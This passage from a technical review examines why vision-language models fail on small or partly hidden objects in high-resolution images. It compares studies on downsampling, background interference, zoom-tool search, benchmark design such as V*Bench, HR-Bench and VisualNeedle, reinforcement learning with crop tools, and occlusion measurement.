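| Masking, or a crop at the same size | 22% | 29% | 15% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Enlarging the received pixels | 42% | 35% | 32% | 29% | 36% | 41% |
| New pixels | 23% | 12% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 23% |

New pixels were necessary for 23 to 50 per cent of rescued failures with 17-fold downsampling, but only 12 to 23 per cent with 4-fold. The share also fell, from 45 to 16 per cent, among the 304 object questions on which the same model needed rescuing at both levels, so the change was not simply the result of different questions failing at each level. Ninety-three of these questions no longer needed new pixels with 4-fold downsampling, while five needed them only then.

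With target size held constant, each doubling of the downsampling multiplied the odds of needing new pixels by 1.5 to 1.6. Going from 4-fold to 17-fold downsampling is about two doublings, which should raise the share needing new pixels on V\*Bench from 12 per cent to between 23 and 26 per cent. The observed share was 23 per cent. Target size had no clear effect on the need for new pixels in the object benchmarks, but enlargement was most often the least demanding fix when the target covered less than half a token.

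A model given an image at native resolution already has every pixel, so zooming in can't add any. Zooming still raised the two Qwen models' scores on V\*Bench by 11 to 15 points, which is the study's clearest evidence that zooming does more than supply pixels.

The categories describe what was enough to fix an error, which is not always what caused it. A crop at the original size removes the background from the second image, but it also points the model to the right place, and either could be why it helps. The share of errors fixable with existing tokens is probably a minimum, since the researchers resupplied those tokens only in simple ways. Training the language model to use them might fix more errors.

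The labels are fairly stable. When Ge and colleagues drew a new random region for every sham, 95 per cent of the object failures and 99 per cent of the text failures that remained in the study kept the same label.

### How much enlargement helps

The researchers then enlarged each target by fixed amounts. The table shows the percentage of rescued failures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly at each magnification per side, starting from images downsampled 17- or 18-fold. A crop from the source file reaches its native resolution at about fourfold magnification.

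| Target and pixels | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench, received pixels | 13 | 54 | 62 | 72 | 69 |
| V\*Bench, source pixels | 13 | 51 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| TextVQA, received pixels | 5 | 36 | 49 | 47 | 38 |
| TextVQA, source pixels | 6 | 71 | 97 | 95 | 94 |

Across the three models, objects had to be enlarged 6 to 12 times per side before the received pixels gave 90 per cent of their best result. This takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens, which would require an extreme amount of computation for a whole photograph but is manageable for one small region. On the object benchmarks, enlarging the source pixels kept helping even beyond native resolution. Going from 4 to 8 times magnification fixed another 8 to 27 per cent of failures, although it added no detail.

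With text, by contrast, enlarging the received pixels had nearly its full benefit by fourfold magnification and then helped less, while using the source pixels fixed almost all the errors. This is probably because downsampling destroys the fine strokes of letters sooner than it destroys a bag's colour, and enlargement cannot restore the lost strokes.

With 17-fold downsampling, 68 to 94 per cent of failures needed no new pixels, counting every failure that some magnification or a simpler method could fix. This range is slightly generous because each question got up to 11 tries at different magnifications. On the object benchmarks, enlarging a random region also produced the right answer at one or more magnifications for 5 to 14 per cent of failures, which is too few for chance to account for the result.

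A system could enlarge the pixels it has and request the source file only if the answer remains uncertain. Ge and colleagues simulated this rule on the rescued object failures, with a confidence threshold of 90 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL would have kept 98 per cent of the corrections while fetching new pixels for 68 per cent of the questions. Qwen3-VL would have fetched them for only 36 per cent, but kept just 81 per cent of the corrections because it more often gave wrong answers with high confidence. In both cases, the extra attempt also requires another run of the encoder.

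### The case for background interference

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude instead in *HiDe* that background interference, not object size, is the main reason models fail on high-resolution images. They enlarged whole V\*Bench photographs without cropping and found no stable gain for Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3, and sometimes a loss on questions about several objects. They then masked the background in 100 steps without changing the resolution. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose as more background disappeared, rose again when they trimmed away the blank area, and fell when they added more blank area.

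These experiments ran close to native resolution. Liu and colleagues allowed the Qwen models up to 16,384 visual tokens, while an average V\*Bench photograph needs about 4,500. The images can't have lost many pixels, so it isn't surprising that extra resolution did little.

The whole-image test is also weaker than it seems. If the same limit of 16,384 tokens applied, software would have undone any enlargement beyond about 1.9 times per side. InternVL3 resizes every image to fit its grid of tiles, so enlarging a photograph beforehand may have barely changed the model's input. Where the enlargement did reach the model, it increased the tokens for the background and the target by the same factor. A zoom gives extra tokens only to the target, so the test doesn't show that extra tokens for the target are useless.

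The researchers used their findings to build HiDe, a method that needs no training. It uses the attention from each meaningful word in the question to locate the relevant regions, cuts them out, and packs them into a compact image that keeps their relative positions. The model then answers using both this image and the original. On V\*Bench, HiDe raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 79.1 to 92.1 per cent and InternVL3-8B's from 80.6 to 91.6 per cent.

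A comparison of different ways to present the same regions is more informative than the overall gain. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores:

| Second image | Attributes | Relative position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Original layout, background masked | 87.8 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Regions pasted in sequence | 94.8 | 73.7 | 86.4 |
| Regions packed together, blank space added up to full size | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
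| Regions packed together, no added space | 94.8 | 88.2 | 92.1 |

Masking alone raised the attribute score by 7 points, which supports the background explanation. Removing the blank space added another 7, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of useless tokens. But they also set a minimum of 256 tokens per image, so the software would enlarge any packed image smaller than about 448 by 448 pixels. V\*Bench's targets are often much smaller than that, so the second gain may come partly from the enlargement that they consider unimportant.

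On questions about relative position, pasting the cropped regions in sequence gave the model clear views of both objects but removed the information about which was on the left, and accuracy was lower than with the original image. A crop that doesn't help is therefore weak evidence that the model could already make out the objects, because the crop may have removed other information the question needed.

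Liu and colleagues' test at low resolution is hard to reconcile with their main claim. When they capped the input at 512 tokens, an average V\*Bench photograph lost nearly nine tenths of its pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 56.5 per cent on attributes and from 76.3 to 64.5 per cent on relative position. The photographs were the same, so more background can't explain the fall. HiDe recovered some of the loss, reaching 73.3 per cent overall, but this was still far below the 92.1 per cent it reached with the larger token budget.

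### Changing the whole image without adding detail

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, tested whether wrong answers persist when an image is altered without changing its content. They ran ten open models on 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks, including some on charts and mathematical diagrams. In one test they enlarged the whole image by up to six times per side. In others they placed the unchanged image on a larger white canvas, extended in one dimension or both.

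Enlarging the image corrected 30 to 48 per cent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the model. Adding white space, which doesn't enlarge anything in the picture, corrected 29 to 49 per cent. A correction after enlargement therefore doesn't show that the error came from a shortage of visual tokens. The corrected answers seem to have been unstable enough that many kinds of disturbance could change them.

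Enlarging the image also caused the models to lose between 11 and 32 per cent of their originally correct answers, averaged over the range of enlargements. Pixtral-12B lost the smallest share, but it lost nearly half when Schild and de Melo added white space in one dimension. They suspect that its training included few images with such unusual shapes.

The correction rates also look too high to describe a single change to the image. With white space centred in one dimension, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 85.8 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 38.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If both figures applied at a typical canvas size, its accuracy would have risen from 60 to 67 per cent, but Schild and de Melo report that this kind of padding lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 per cent. The correction figure probably counts a wrong answer as corrected if the model got it right at any of several sizes, which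 gives the model repeated chances to guess. There is no control to show how many corrections chance would produce.

They conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from fundamental limits in reasoning, but the data don't support this. A model that changes its answer when someone adds a white border may have guessed both times, and a correct guess doesn't show that it can reason about the picture. The experiment is much better evidence that a score at a single resolution is an unreliable measure of what a model can do.

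Schild and de Melo replaced the irrelevant parts of V\*Bench photographs with white to check that white areas were not harmful in themselves. All the models they tested improved, which agrees with HiDe. The two studies disagree about adding blank space. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy, whereas Schild and de Melo found that models with native-resolution input lost little accuracy when the canvas was extended in both dimensions. The different questions may explain this, because a tiny target in a V\*Bench photograph is easier to lose among blank tokens than a chart that fills the original image.

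### How far the pixel budget reconciles the studies

Ge and colleagues argue that which of these explanations applies depends on the pixel budget. Near native resolution, the model already has the pixels and often enough tokens, so removing background or reusing tokens is usually enough to correct the error. HiDe's masking experiment falls in this range. Enlarging the object matters more as downsampling increases, and under strong downsampling, correcting many failures requires new pixels.

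This fits the masking experiments well. InternVL3's finest setting still downsampled images 2.8-fold, yet none of the rescued V\*Bench failures needed new pixels. Existing tokens fixed 40 per cent of them, masking or a same-size crop another 31 per cent, and enlargement the remaining 29 per cent. With 17-fold downsampling, 24 per cent of the rescued failures needed new pixels. Liu and colleagues' capped test supports the same conclusion, since a smaller budget alone caused many new errors.

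The budget does not resolve the apparent conflict over whole-image enlargement. Liu and colleagues report average accuracy, in which corrections and new mistakes cancel out, while Schild and de Melo count the corrections separately. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and enlargement corrects 12 of its 40 errors but makes 12 of its correct answers wrong, its accuracy stays at 60 per cent while its correction rate is 30 per cent. Both studies could therefore be right about the same model at the same budget.

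### Limits of a correctly placed crop

The decomposition assumes that someone knows where the target is. When Ge and colleagues asked the models to mark it themselves on images downsampled 17-fold, their boxes covered the target's centre for only 19 to 62 per cent of questions. With those boxes, 33 to 78 per cent of the rescued failures were still wrong after every type of second look. The researchers conclude that finding the region is the larger obstacle when the first view is coarse.

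That seems to conflict with the earlier claim that models attend to the right region. The measurements differ, since a model can attend more to a region and still fail to output usable coordinates. InternVL3 produced very large boxes, and Qwen2.5-VL gave no box for 38 per cent of the V\*Bench questions. But LLaVA-1.5's difficulty with shrunken V\*Bench photographs suggests that models also have trouble locating objects, not only reporting their coordinates.

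The study also leaves out every failure that zooming in cannot fix. With 17-fold downsampling, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed about 100 of the 191 V\*Bench questions, and the crop corrected 75 of them. On ZoomBench it failed roughly 650 of 844, and the crop corrected only 128. The finding that most failures did not need new pixels therefore applies to only about a fifth of its errors on ZoomBench. The other errors may involve counting, reasoning, wrong labels or crops that remove necessary context.

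Zooming also sometimes makes a correct answer wrong. At the coarsest setting, it corrected Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to 135 ZoomBench questions but made 53 correct answers wrong. Ge and colleagues did not study these new errors, although a system that zooms by default would make them too.

All three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the benchmark questions are about small things with familiar names. Larger models may make better use of the tokens they already receive, which would shift failures away from the categories that need enlargement. Outside researchers can't run the conditions that reuse visual tokens on a commercial model without access to those tokens, but they can still compare an enlarged crop of the pixels the model received with one from the source file.

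## What does a score measure when the model may zoom in?

When Ge and colleagues enlarged a target, they already knew where it was. A model working alone has to find the target first, and many systems now let it search by cropping the image repeatedly. Its score then depends on where it looks as well as what it recognises there.

### The search loop

*VisualNeedle* describes a simple version of the loop. The model starts with the question and the whole image. At each step, it either answers or gives the coordinates of a box. If it gives a box, software crops that region, the encoder turns the crop into new visual tokens, and the model processes them along with everything it has already received. The model can then crop the original image or an earlier crop, and the loop continues until it answers or reaches a limit.

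SEAL, which Wu and Xie built in 2023, split this work between two models. The answering model first judged whether the whole image was enough to answer the question. If not, it listed the objects it needed to find, and a search model tried to locate each one. If its confidence was low, the search model made a heat map of where the object might be. If the map had no clear peak, the model named a likely place for such an object and mapped that place instead. SEAL then cut the image into four equal pieces, all in one row or column if the image was very wide or tall, and continued searching in the most promising piece. The search ended when the model found the object or the pieces became too small.

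This search took 4.65 steps on average to reach a target, compared with 6.62 for the best method that ignored what was in the image. Both averages exclude targets that the search never found. The same answering model scored 45.02 per cent on V\*Bench without any search and about 62 per cent with an ordinary object detector. SEAL scored 75.39 per cent, so searching in stages contributed substantially to its result. The search took about 6 seconds per target on one graphics processor.

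OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, brought the search into a single model's reasoning. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists o3's V\*Bench score as 95.7 per cent. Two open models, DeepEyes and Mini-o3, learned to search through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and training makes the choices in its more successful attempts more likely. Most such projects first fine-tune the model on worked examples to teach it the format for requesting a crop, but DeepEyes skipped this stage. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 78.5 per cent on V\*Bench without a tool. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.6 per cent for DeepEyes and 88.2 per cent for Mini-o3.

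Rewarding a model for its final answer is an imprecise way to teach it to search. The model loses credit for a good crop if it then misreads it, and gains credit for a useless crop if it guesses correctly. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) sorted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on V\*Bench by whether the crop held enough evidence to answer. About 74 per cent of the errors came from looking in the wrong place. After DeepEyes-style training the share was 79 per cent, but these percentages rest on very few questions. Accuracy rose from 87.96 to 90.05 per cent, as total errors fell from 23 to 19 and errors from looking in the wrong place fell from about 17 to 15.

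To correct this, the researchers had the model try several alternative boxes from the same point in its reasoning. A second model judged whether each crop contained enough evidence, and training used that judgment to reward or penalize only the part of the output that specified the box. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on V\*Bench and both versions of HR-Bench by 4 to 5 points.

*LogT* (Fu, You and colleagues, 2026) improved the worked examples instead. Its 7,100 examples show a model answering easy questions directly, moving from a landmark to the target (first the person, then the person's backpack), or searching a crowded scene section by section. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone beat Mini-o3 on average across seven test sets, and adding simple reinforcement learning increased the lead to 9.59 points. The photographs came from SA-1B, which also supplied the images in V\*Bench,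 so familiar kinds of scene may explain some of the lead on V\*Bench.

### V\*Bench and HR-Bench in 2026

Wei and colleagues measured two Qwen3-VL models with and without the official zoom tool. The table also includes their results for larger models that answered from the whole image.

| Model | V\*Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, whole image | 80.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
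| Qwen3-VL-4B, with zoom | 88.0 | 81.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole image | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with zoom | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, whole image | 88.0 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.1, whole image | 70.2 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole image | 86.4 | 87.9 | 85.0 |

With the zoom tool, the 4-billion-parameter model matched the 235-billion one on V\*Bench but scored 7 points lower on the 8K images. The 8-billion model gained only 3.7 points on V\*Bench. In tests by Ge and colleagues, correctly placed crops raised V\*Bench scores by 11 to 15 points, from somewhat lower starting scores, so the model probably misses part of the benefit when it chooses where to zoom.

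*VisualNeedle* gives scores for nine models that could crop freely, including some of the strongest from early 2026. It also includes two controls. In one, the models received only the question. In the other, they received the whole image and could ask for crops, but every crop came back as a black rectangle. These are five of the nine:

| Model | V\*Bench, question only | V\*Bench, black crops | V\*Bench, real crops | HR-Bench, question only | HR-Bench, black crops | HR-Bench, real crops |
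|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 84.3 | 97.4 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.4 | 75.9 | 97.4 | 43.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 33.5 | 80.6 | 93.7 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 90.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1 | 82.7 | 93.2 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 86.0 |

V\*Bench no longer separates strong models that can zoom. All nine scored between 91.6 and 97.4 per cent, a range of 11 questions out of 191. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed five questions, and people missed two. A score near 95 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so most of the differences could be due to chance. HR-Bench scores vary a little more, from 84 to 94.5 per cent, but GPT-5.4 exceeds the human average on both versions. Both benchmarks still distinguish models that see each image only once, as GPT-5.1's scores show.

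Another problem with HR-Bench is that most of these models score well above 40 per cent without any image, where random guessing would score 25. On V\*Bench, models given only the question scored at most 10 points above guessing.

The researchers conclude from the black crops that a model can largely solve both benchmarks without relying much on what the tool returns. That seems right for V\*Bench, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut, because the models still had the whole photograph, and at about 4 megapixels many targets may have been recognisable without zooming in.

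Black crops are also a poor substitute for having no tool. On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 9 points lower with the image and black crops than with no image, and Kimi K2.5 scored 6 points lower. The black crops must have disrupted the models' answers, perhaps by leading them to answer as if the target weren't visible. The difference between real and black crops therefore exaggerates what the tool contributes. The whole-image score with the tool switched off is a fairer baseline.

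### Harder tests of search

The images in VisualProbe, a benchmark released with Mini-o3, contain small targets among many similar objects. Those in the hardest of its three levels average about 21 megapixels, five times as many as in V\*Bench, and a detector finds more objects in them. But this level has only 106 questions, so a score of 50 per cent could be off by nearly 10 points either way through sampling alone.

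O3-Bench, which Li and colleagues introduced with *InSight-o3*, requires a model to do more than find one target. It has 345 questions about 204 images of charts and maps. A model might have to find a symbol in a map's legend, locate it on the map and work out the shortest route from it. GPT-5 drafted questions from descriptions of separate regions, without seeing the whole image, and people corrected or rewrote them. Each question has six options, including one stating that none of the others is right.

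OpenAI's o3 scored 40.8 per cent, where guessing would score about 17 per cent. GPT-5-mini scored 39.0 per cent, but its score isn't fully comparable because the researchers had used the model to help filter out easy questions.

Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5-mini a separate search model. GPT-5-mini describes the region it wants, such as "the chart showing the company's revenue in the last decade", and the search model returns a crop. Part of the search model's training rewarded it for how closely its box overlapped the correct one, and the rest for whether the crop helped the reasoning model reach the right answer. GPT-5-mini's score rose to 61.5 per cent, so many of its earlier errors came from failing to find or read the evidence. The remaining errors could come from either search or reasoning, and the score alone doesn't show which.

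ZoomBench makes part of this distinction directly by having each model answer every question twice, once from the full photograph and once from the correct crop. Wei and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the zooming gap. They had a strong model write the 845 questions about small crops, and people checked them against both the crop and the full photograph. The questions cover counting, text, colour, shape, material and object identity.

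| Model | Full photograph | Correct crop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 78.3 | 19.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3 | 73.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.1 | 72.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.2 | 70.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9 | 63.1 | 25.2 |

Even the best model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong when it had the right crop, and better search can't correct those errors. Counting was the hardest category in both views for most models. The gap between the two views may also come partly from questions that are clear in a crop but ambiguous in the full scene. If a crop shows one red sign and the photograph contains three signs, "What colour is the sign?" has a single answer only in the crop. The human check should have removed most such cases.

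### Questions that nobody can answer at a glance

The 300 questions in *VisualNeedle* are about images of crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps. People searched each full-resolution image for a small piece of evidence, such as the title of one book on a shelf, and wrote a free-text question about it. The images average 7.5 megapixels, well below HR-Bench's average, but a program that divides images into separate regions found more than twice as many regions per image as in V\*Bench or HR-Bench.

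The table shows accuracy under four conditions. It also gives the percentage of runs in which at least one crop contained the whole target, and the average number of crops per question.

| Model | Question only | Whole image | Black crops | Real crops | Target in a crop | Crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 | 16.3 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 77.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 3.9 |
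| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 8.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 36.8 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 31.2 | 77.0 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 51.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 20.3 | 1.6 |

No model reached 9 per cent from the question alone, so the language prior is weak here, unlike in HR-Bench. Adding the whole image raised the nine models' scores by only 3 to 11 points, while adding real crops raised them by up to 40 more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on V\*Bench but are 25 points apart here.

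That difference doesn't seem to come from how often the models found the target, since both got it into a crop in about 77 per cent of runs. When GPT-5.4 did so, it took an average of 2.2 crops and then made almost 10 more. Either it couldn't recognise the target, or it didn't realise that the target was in the crop. But a very large crop also counts as containing the target, so some of GPT-5.4's successes may have been crops too wide to help. Qwen3-VL-235B, by contrast, rarely looked closely enough to reach the target at all.

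Zooming also made some correct answers wrong. With crops, GPT-5.4 corrected 75 of its errors but got 20 questions wrong that it had answered correctly from the whole image. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected 129 errors and got 15 such questions wrong.

Twelve people who had not helped to build the benchmark also answered the questions, with three people answering each one. They could zoom freely for up to five minutes and took a little over three minutes on average. The majority answer was right for 63.00 per cent of questions, and at least one of the three people was right for 74.67 per cent. The researchers present Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 56.00 per cent as below human performance, but this compares one attempt by the model with a majority vote among three people.

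The two human figures give a rough estimate of one person's score. If a correct majority means that at least two of the three people were right, then at least two were right on 189 questions and exactly one was right on another 35. Together, the three therefore gave between 413 and 602 correct answers out of 900, an average of 46 to 67 per cent per person. Gemini's score is in the middle of that range, so it may already match a typical annotator. On the quarter of questions that all three people missed, the target may be extremely hard to find or the reference answer may be wrong.

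### What a model learns from training with a zoom tool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested whether reinforcement learning with a crop tool makes a model better at zooming. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions and saved 21 versions of each model during training. Each version answered six sets of questions from V\*Bench, HR-Bench and VisualProbe, once with the tool and once without.

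They then split the tool's net effect into four parts:

tool's advantage = errors corrected after a crop + errors corrected without a crop − right answers lost after a crop − right answers lost without a crop.

The two parts without a crop are needed because instructions for using a tool can change an answer even when the model never uses the tool.

In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. When the tool is available, cropping corrects 10 errors and the model corrects 2 more without cropping, but cropping makes 3 right answers wrong and 1 more becomes wrong without a crop. The score with the tool is 68, an advantage of 8 points. After training, the model answers 70 correctly without the tool. Cropping now corrects 8 errors and makes 1 right answer wrong, and the model corrects 1 error without cropping, so the score with the tool is 78. The entire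 10-point rise came from better unaided answers, because the tool's advantage is still 8 points.

The real results look much like this. As training went on, crops spoiled fewer answers, but they didn't steadily correct more errors. Corrections declined throughout for Qwen3-VL, which had trained with a zoom tool before release. For Qwen2.5-VL, they rose early and then levelled off. Ma and colleagues also ran the same training without any tool, and unaided accuracy was almost the same. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4 per cent after training without the tool and 63.6 after training with it, while Qwen3-VL scored 67.8 and 68.1. Practice in zooming evidently didn't cause the improvement in the models' unaided answers.

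To summarise the tool's role, Ma and colleagues added up how far unaided accuracy and the tool's advantage each moved from their starting values during training. Changes in the tool's advantage made up 30 per cent of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL. These percentages count falls as well as rises, so they are not shares of the improvement. Qwen3-VL's tool advantage shrank because its unaided accuracy rose faster than its accuracy with the tool.

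The advantage from zooming can shrink without a model getting worse at it, because as unaided accuracy improves, the errors left for the tool to correct get harder. After training, the models' success with a crop rose substantially on the questions they had failed before training, but improved little on those they still couldn't answer without the tool.

The researchers also examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, with and without the tool. In 271 of them, the trained model never asked for a crop. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 of these and judged that the model should have cropped in 82. If the sample is representative, the model should have cropped but didn't in about 60 per cent of the 370 failures. In the other 99 questions, where the model did crop, 52 crops were wrong, 37 showed enough for a person to answer, and 10 showed the right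 place but were still hard to make out.

Yang and colleagues train one copy of a model to write questions, rewarding it for the difference between another copy's accuracy with and without tools. This favours questions that can be answered only with a tool. After three rounds, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had been fine-tuned to use tools improved from 72.7 to 78.5 per cent on V\*Bench. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scores 78.5, so on this benchmark the training only recovered what fine-tuning had lost. On HR-Bench 4K, the final score of 73.8 was about 2 points above the original model's.

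### Zooming only during training

If most of the benefit ends up in the model's unaided answers, it may be possible to do the zooming before the model is used. Wei and colleagues tried this by cropping small regions from photographs and having large models write questions about each crop. They kept only the answers on which those models largely agreed. They then paired each question with the full photograph, drew a box around the relevant region to prevent ambiguity, and used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on 74,000 such examples. They tested the trained models without boxes or zooming.

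The trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.1 per cent on V\*Bench, 84.4 on HR-Bench 4K and 82.0 on HR-Bench 8K. It scored 1 to 4 points higher than the untrained model did with a zoom tool, and ran about ten times faster than systems that zoom. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, the drawn box raised the average over six benchmarks from 68.04 to 70.89 per cent.

On ZoomBench, the same model improved from 37.9 to 58.1 per cent, a much larger gain than on the other two benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from practice with the question style, since Wei and colleagues used the same method to write the benchmark and the training questions. The model also improved from 63.1 to 73.4 per cent when it was given the correct crops and did not have to find the target. About half of the gain on full photographs could therefore come from answering this kind of question better once the evidence is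 in view.

### What has to accompany a score with tools

When a model can use tools such as zoom, its score measures search and recognition together. If one system finds 80 per cent of targets and recognises 70 per cent of those, it scores 56 per cent, ignoring lucky guesses. Another that finds 60 per cent and recognises 93 per cent of those also scores about 56 per cent. The score alone doesn't show that the first system needs better recognition and the second better search.

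A report should therefore state whether the model had a zoom tool, and give the model's score without the tool on the same questions. It should also give the pixel budget for the first view and for each crop, and say whether crops come from the original file or a shrunken copy. These details affect scores even on familiar benchmarks. Wei and colleagues measured 90.1 per cent on V\*Bench for Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool, while *Learning Where to Look* gives 87.96 for the same model with a similar tool. The difference is four questions, which is as large as some claimed improvements.

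The limit on turns and the number the model used also matter. *VisualNeedle* allowed up to 100 crops per question, which few working systems could allow. Every crop requires another pass through the encoder and gives the language model more tokens to process, so a report should include the time or computation per question. Over the 300 questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 3,322 crops per run, about three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but answered far fewer questions correctly.

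## How well do models recognise partly hidden objects?

Zooming in can make a small object recognisable, but it cannot reveal a part hidden behind something else, so the model has to name the object from what remains in view. Researchers hide objects in several ways, and the choice of method greatly affects the results. A model can cope with losing four fifths of an image in one test and do badly after a much smaller loss in another.

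### How researchers hide part of an object

In symbols, an object's occlusion rate is

*r* = *H* / (*H* + *V*),

where *H* is the number of hidden pixels and *V* the number of visible ones. *V* is easy to count, but an ordinary photograph contains no record of *H*.

One way to measure how much of an object is hidden is to ask people to draw its full outline, including the part they can't see. Yun and Yang (2026) used two datasets annotated this way in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*. The occlusion rate is the percentage of the outlined area that is hidden, so it depends partly on the annotator's guess. If 6,000 pixels of a dog are visible behind a sofa, one annotator might draw a whole dog of 10,000 pixels and another a dog of 12,500, giving rates of 40 and 52 per cent. Yun and Yang call anything above 50 per cent hard, so the two annotators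 would put the same dog in different groups. Heavily occluded objects are also rare in these datasets because they are difficult to annotate. The rate ignores everything outside the frame, so a horse cut in half by the edge of the photograph, with nothing in front of it, has an occlusion rate of zero.

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, used 88,000 crops of objects from videos whose annotators had sorted each object into one of three levels: fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. These labels are easier to get right than exact outlines, but the middle level includes both a parrot with one covered claw and a parrot with half its body covered.

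Researchers who paste an occluder over a complete object know *H* exactly. Liu and colleagues built the 1,365 images of O-Bench in layers and tried to keep the combinations plausible. Kassaw and colleagues pasted objects from COCO at nearly random positions, which can put a boat in front of a parrot. Wrong lighting and unnaturally sharp edges may also help a model separate the occluder from the target.

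Solid shapes are even simpler occluders. Kassaw and colleagues used white and black boxes, and *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, 2025) used black boxes in a counting task. A plain box hides the target without adding anything a model might name instead, whereas a real occluder is often a recognisable object. Scattered patches and simulated snow have the same limitation, and real snow also blurs a scene and lowers its contrast.

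Researchers using solid or scattered masks often report the share of the whole image covered, which can differ greatly from the occlusion rate. If a tank fills the right-hand 60 per cent of a photograph and a grey panel slides in from the left, the tank's occlusion rate is zero when the panel covers 40 per cent of the image and 50 per cent when it covers 70 per cent. Snow that covers 40 per cent of the image hides about 40 per cent of the tank, wherever the tank is.

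Kassaw and colleagues tested whether 14 image classifiers rank in the same order under artificial occluders (four kinds of box, and pasted objects) as under natural ones. Their test statistics correspond to an agreement between rankings of 0.91 for light occlusion and 0.84 for heavy, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is identical rankings. They conclude that any of these occluders is suitable for measuring the effect on accuracy, but similar rankings don't establish that the occluders reduce accuracy by similar amounts. If a white box lowered every model's accuracy by 10 points and a real object lowered it by 30, the models would still rank in the same order.

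### When the object is also small

An object of 40 by 40 pixels covers 1,600 pixels, which puts it above COCO's limit of 1,024 for small objects. At 60 per cent occlusion, only 640 pixels are visible, well below the limit. The visible area is

*V* = *F*(1 − *r*),

where *F* is the object's full area, so this object drops below the limit once its occlusion rate passes 36 per cent. Whether it counts as small then depends on whether the researcher measures the full outline or the visible part.

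Two objects with the same visible area can give a model very different information. A complete bicycle of 25 by 25 pixels covers 625 pixels. A bicycle of 40 by 40 pixels that is 60% hidden has about the same visible area, 640 pixels. The smaller bicycle shows both wheels and the frame in coarse form, while the larger one might show only a single wheel, with 1.6 times as much detail along each side. The 640 visible pixels could also form either one solid strip or a row of slivers between fence posts, and the slivers would share their visual tokens with the fence.

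No published test of VLMs appears to vary size and occlusion together. To isolate the effect of occlusion, Kassaw and colleagues removed blurred images and targets of fewer than 10,000 pixels from the part of their dataset that they showed to people. However, the smallest remaining target is six times as large as the 40-pixel object.

A joint test would show the same objects at several sizes and several occlusion rates. Suppose that shrinking an object lowers accuracy from 90 to 72 per cent, and hiding part of it lowers accuracy to 63 per cent. If the two effects multiplied, accuracy on small, partly hidden objects would be about 50 per cent. A score of 30 per cent would mean that each difficulty makes the other worse. Nobody can predict the combined effect from separate benchmarks of small objects and occluded ones.

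### Missing patches and real occluders

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which let every patch of an image exchange information with every other. Older convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels first and relate distant parts of the image only later. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs by dividing ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacking out a random selection.

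With half of the squares missing, a transformer called DeiT-S classified 70 per cent of the photographs correctly, while ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, scored 0.1 per cent. The larger DeiT-B scored 37 per cent with nine tenths of the image missing.

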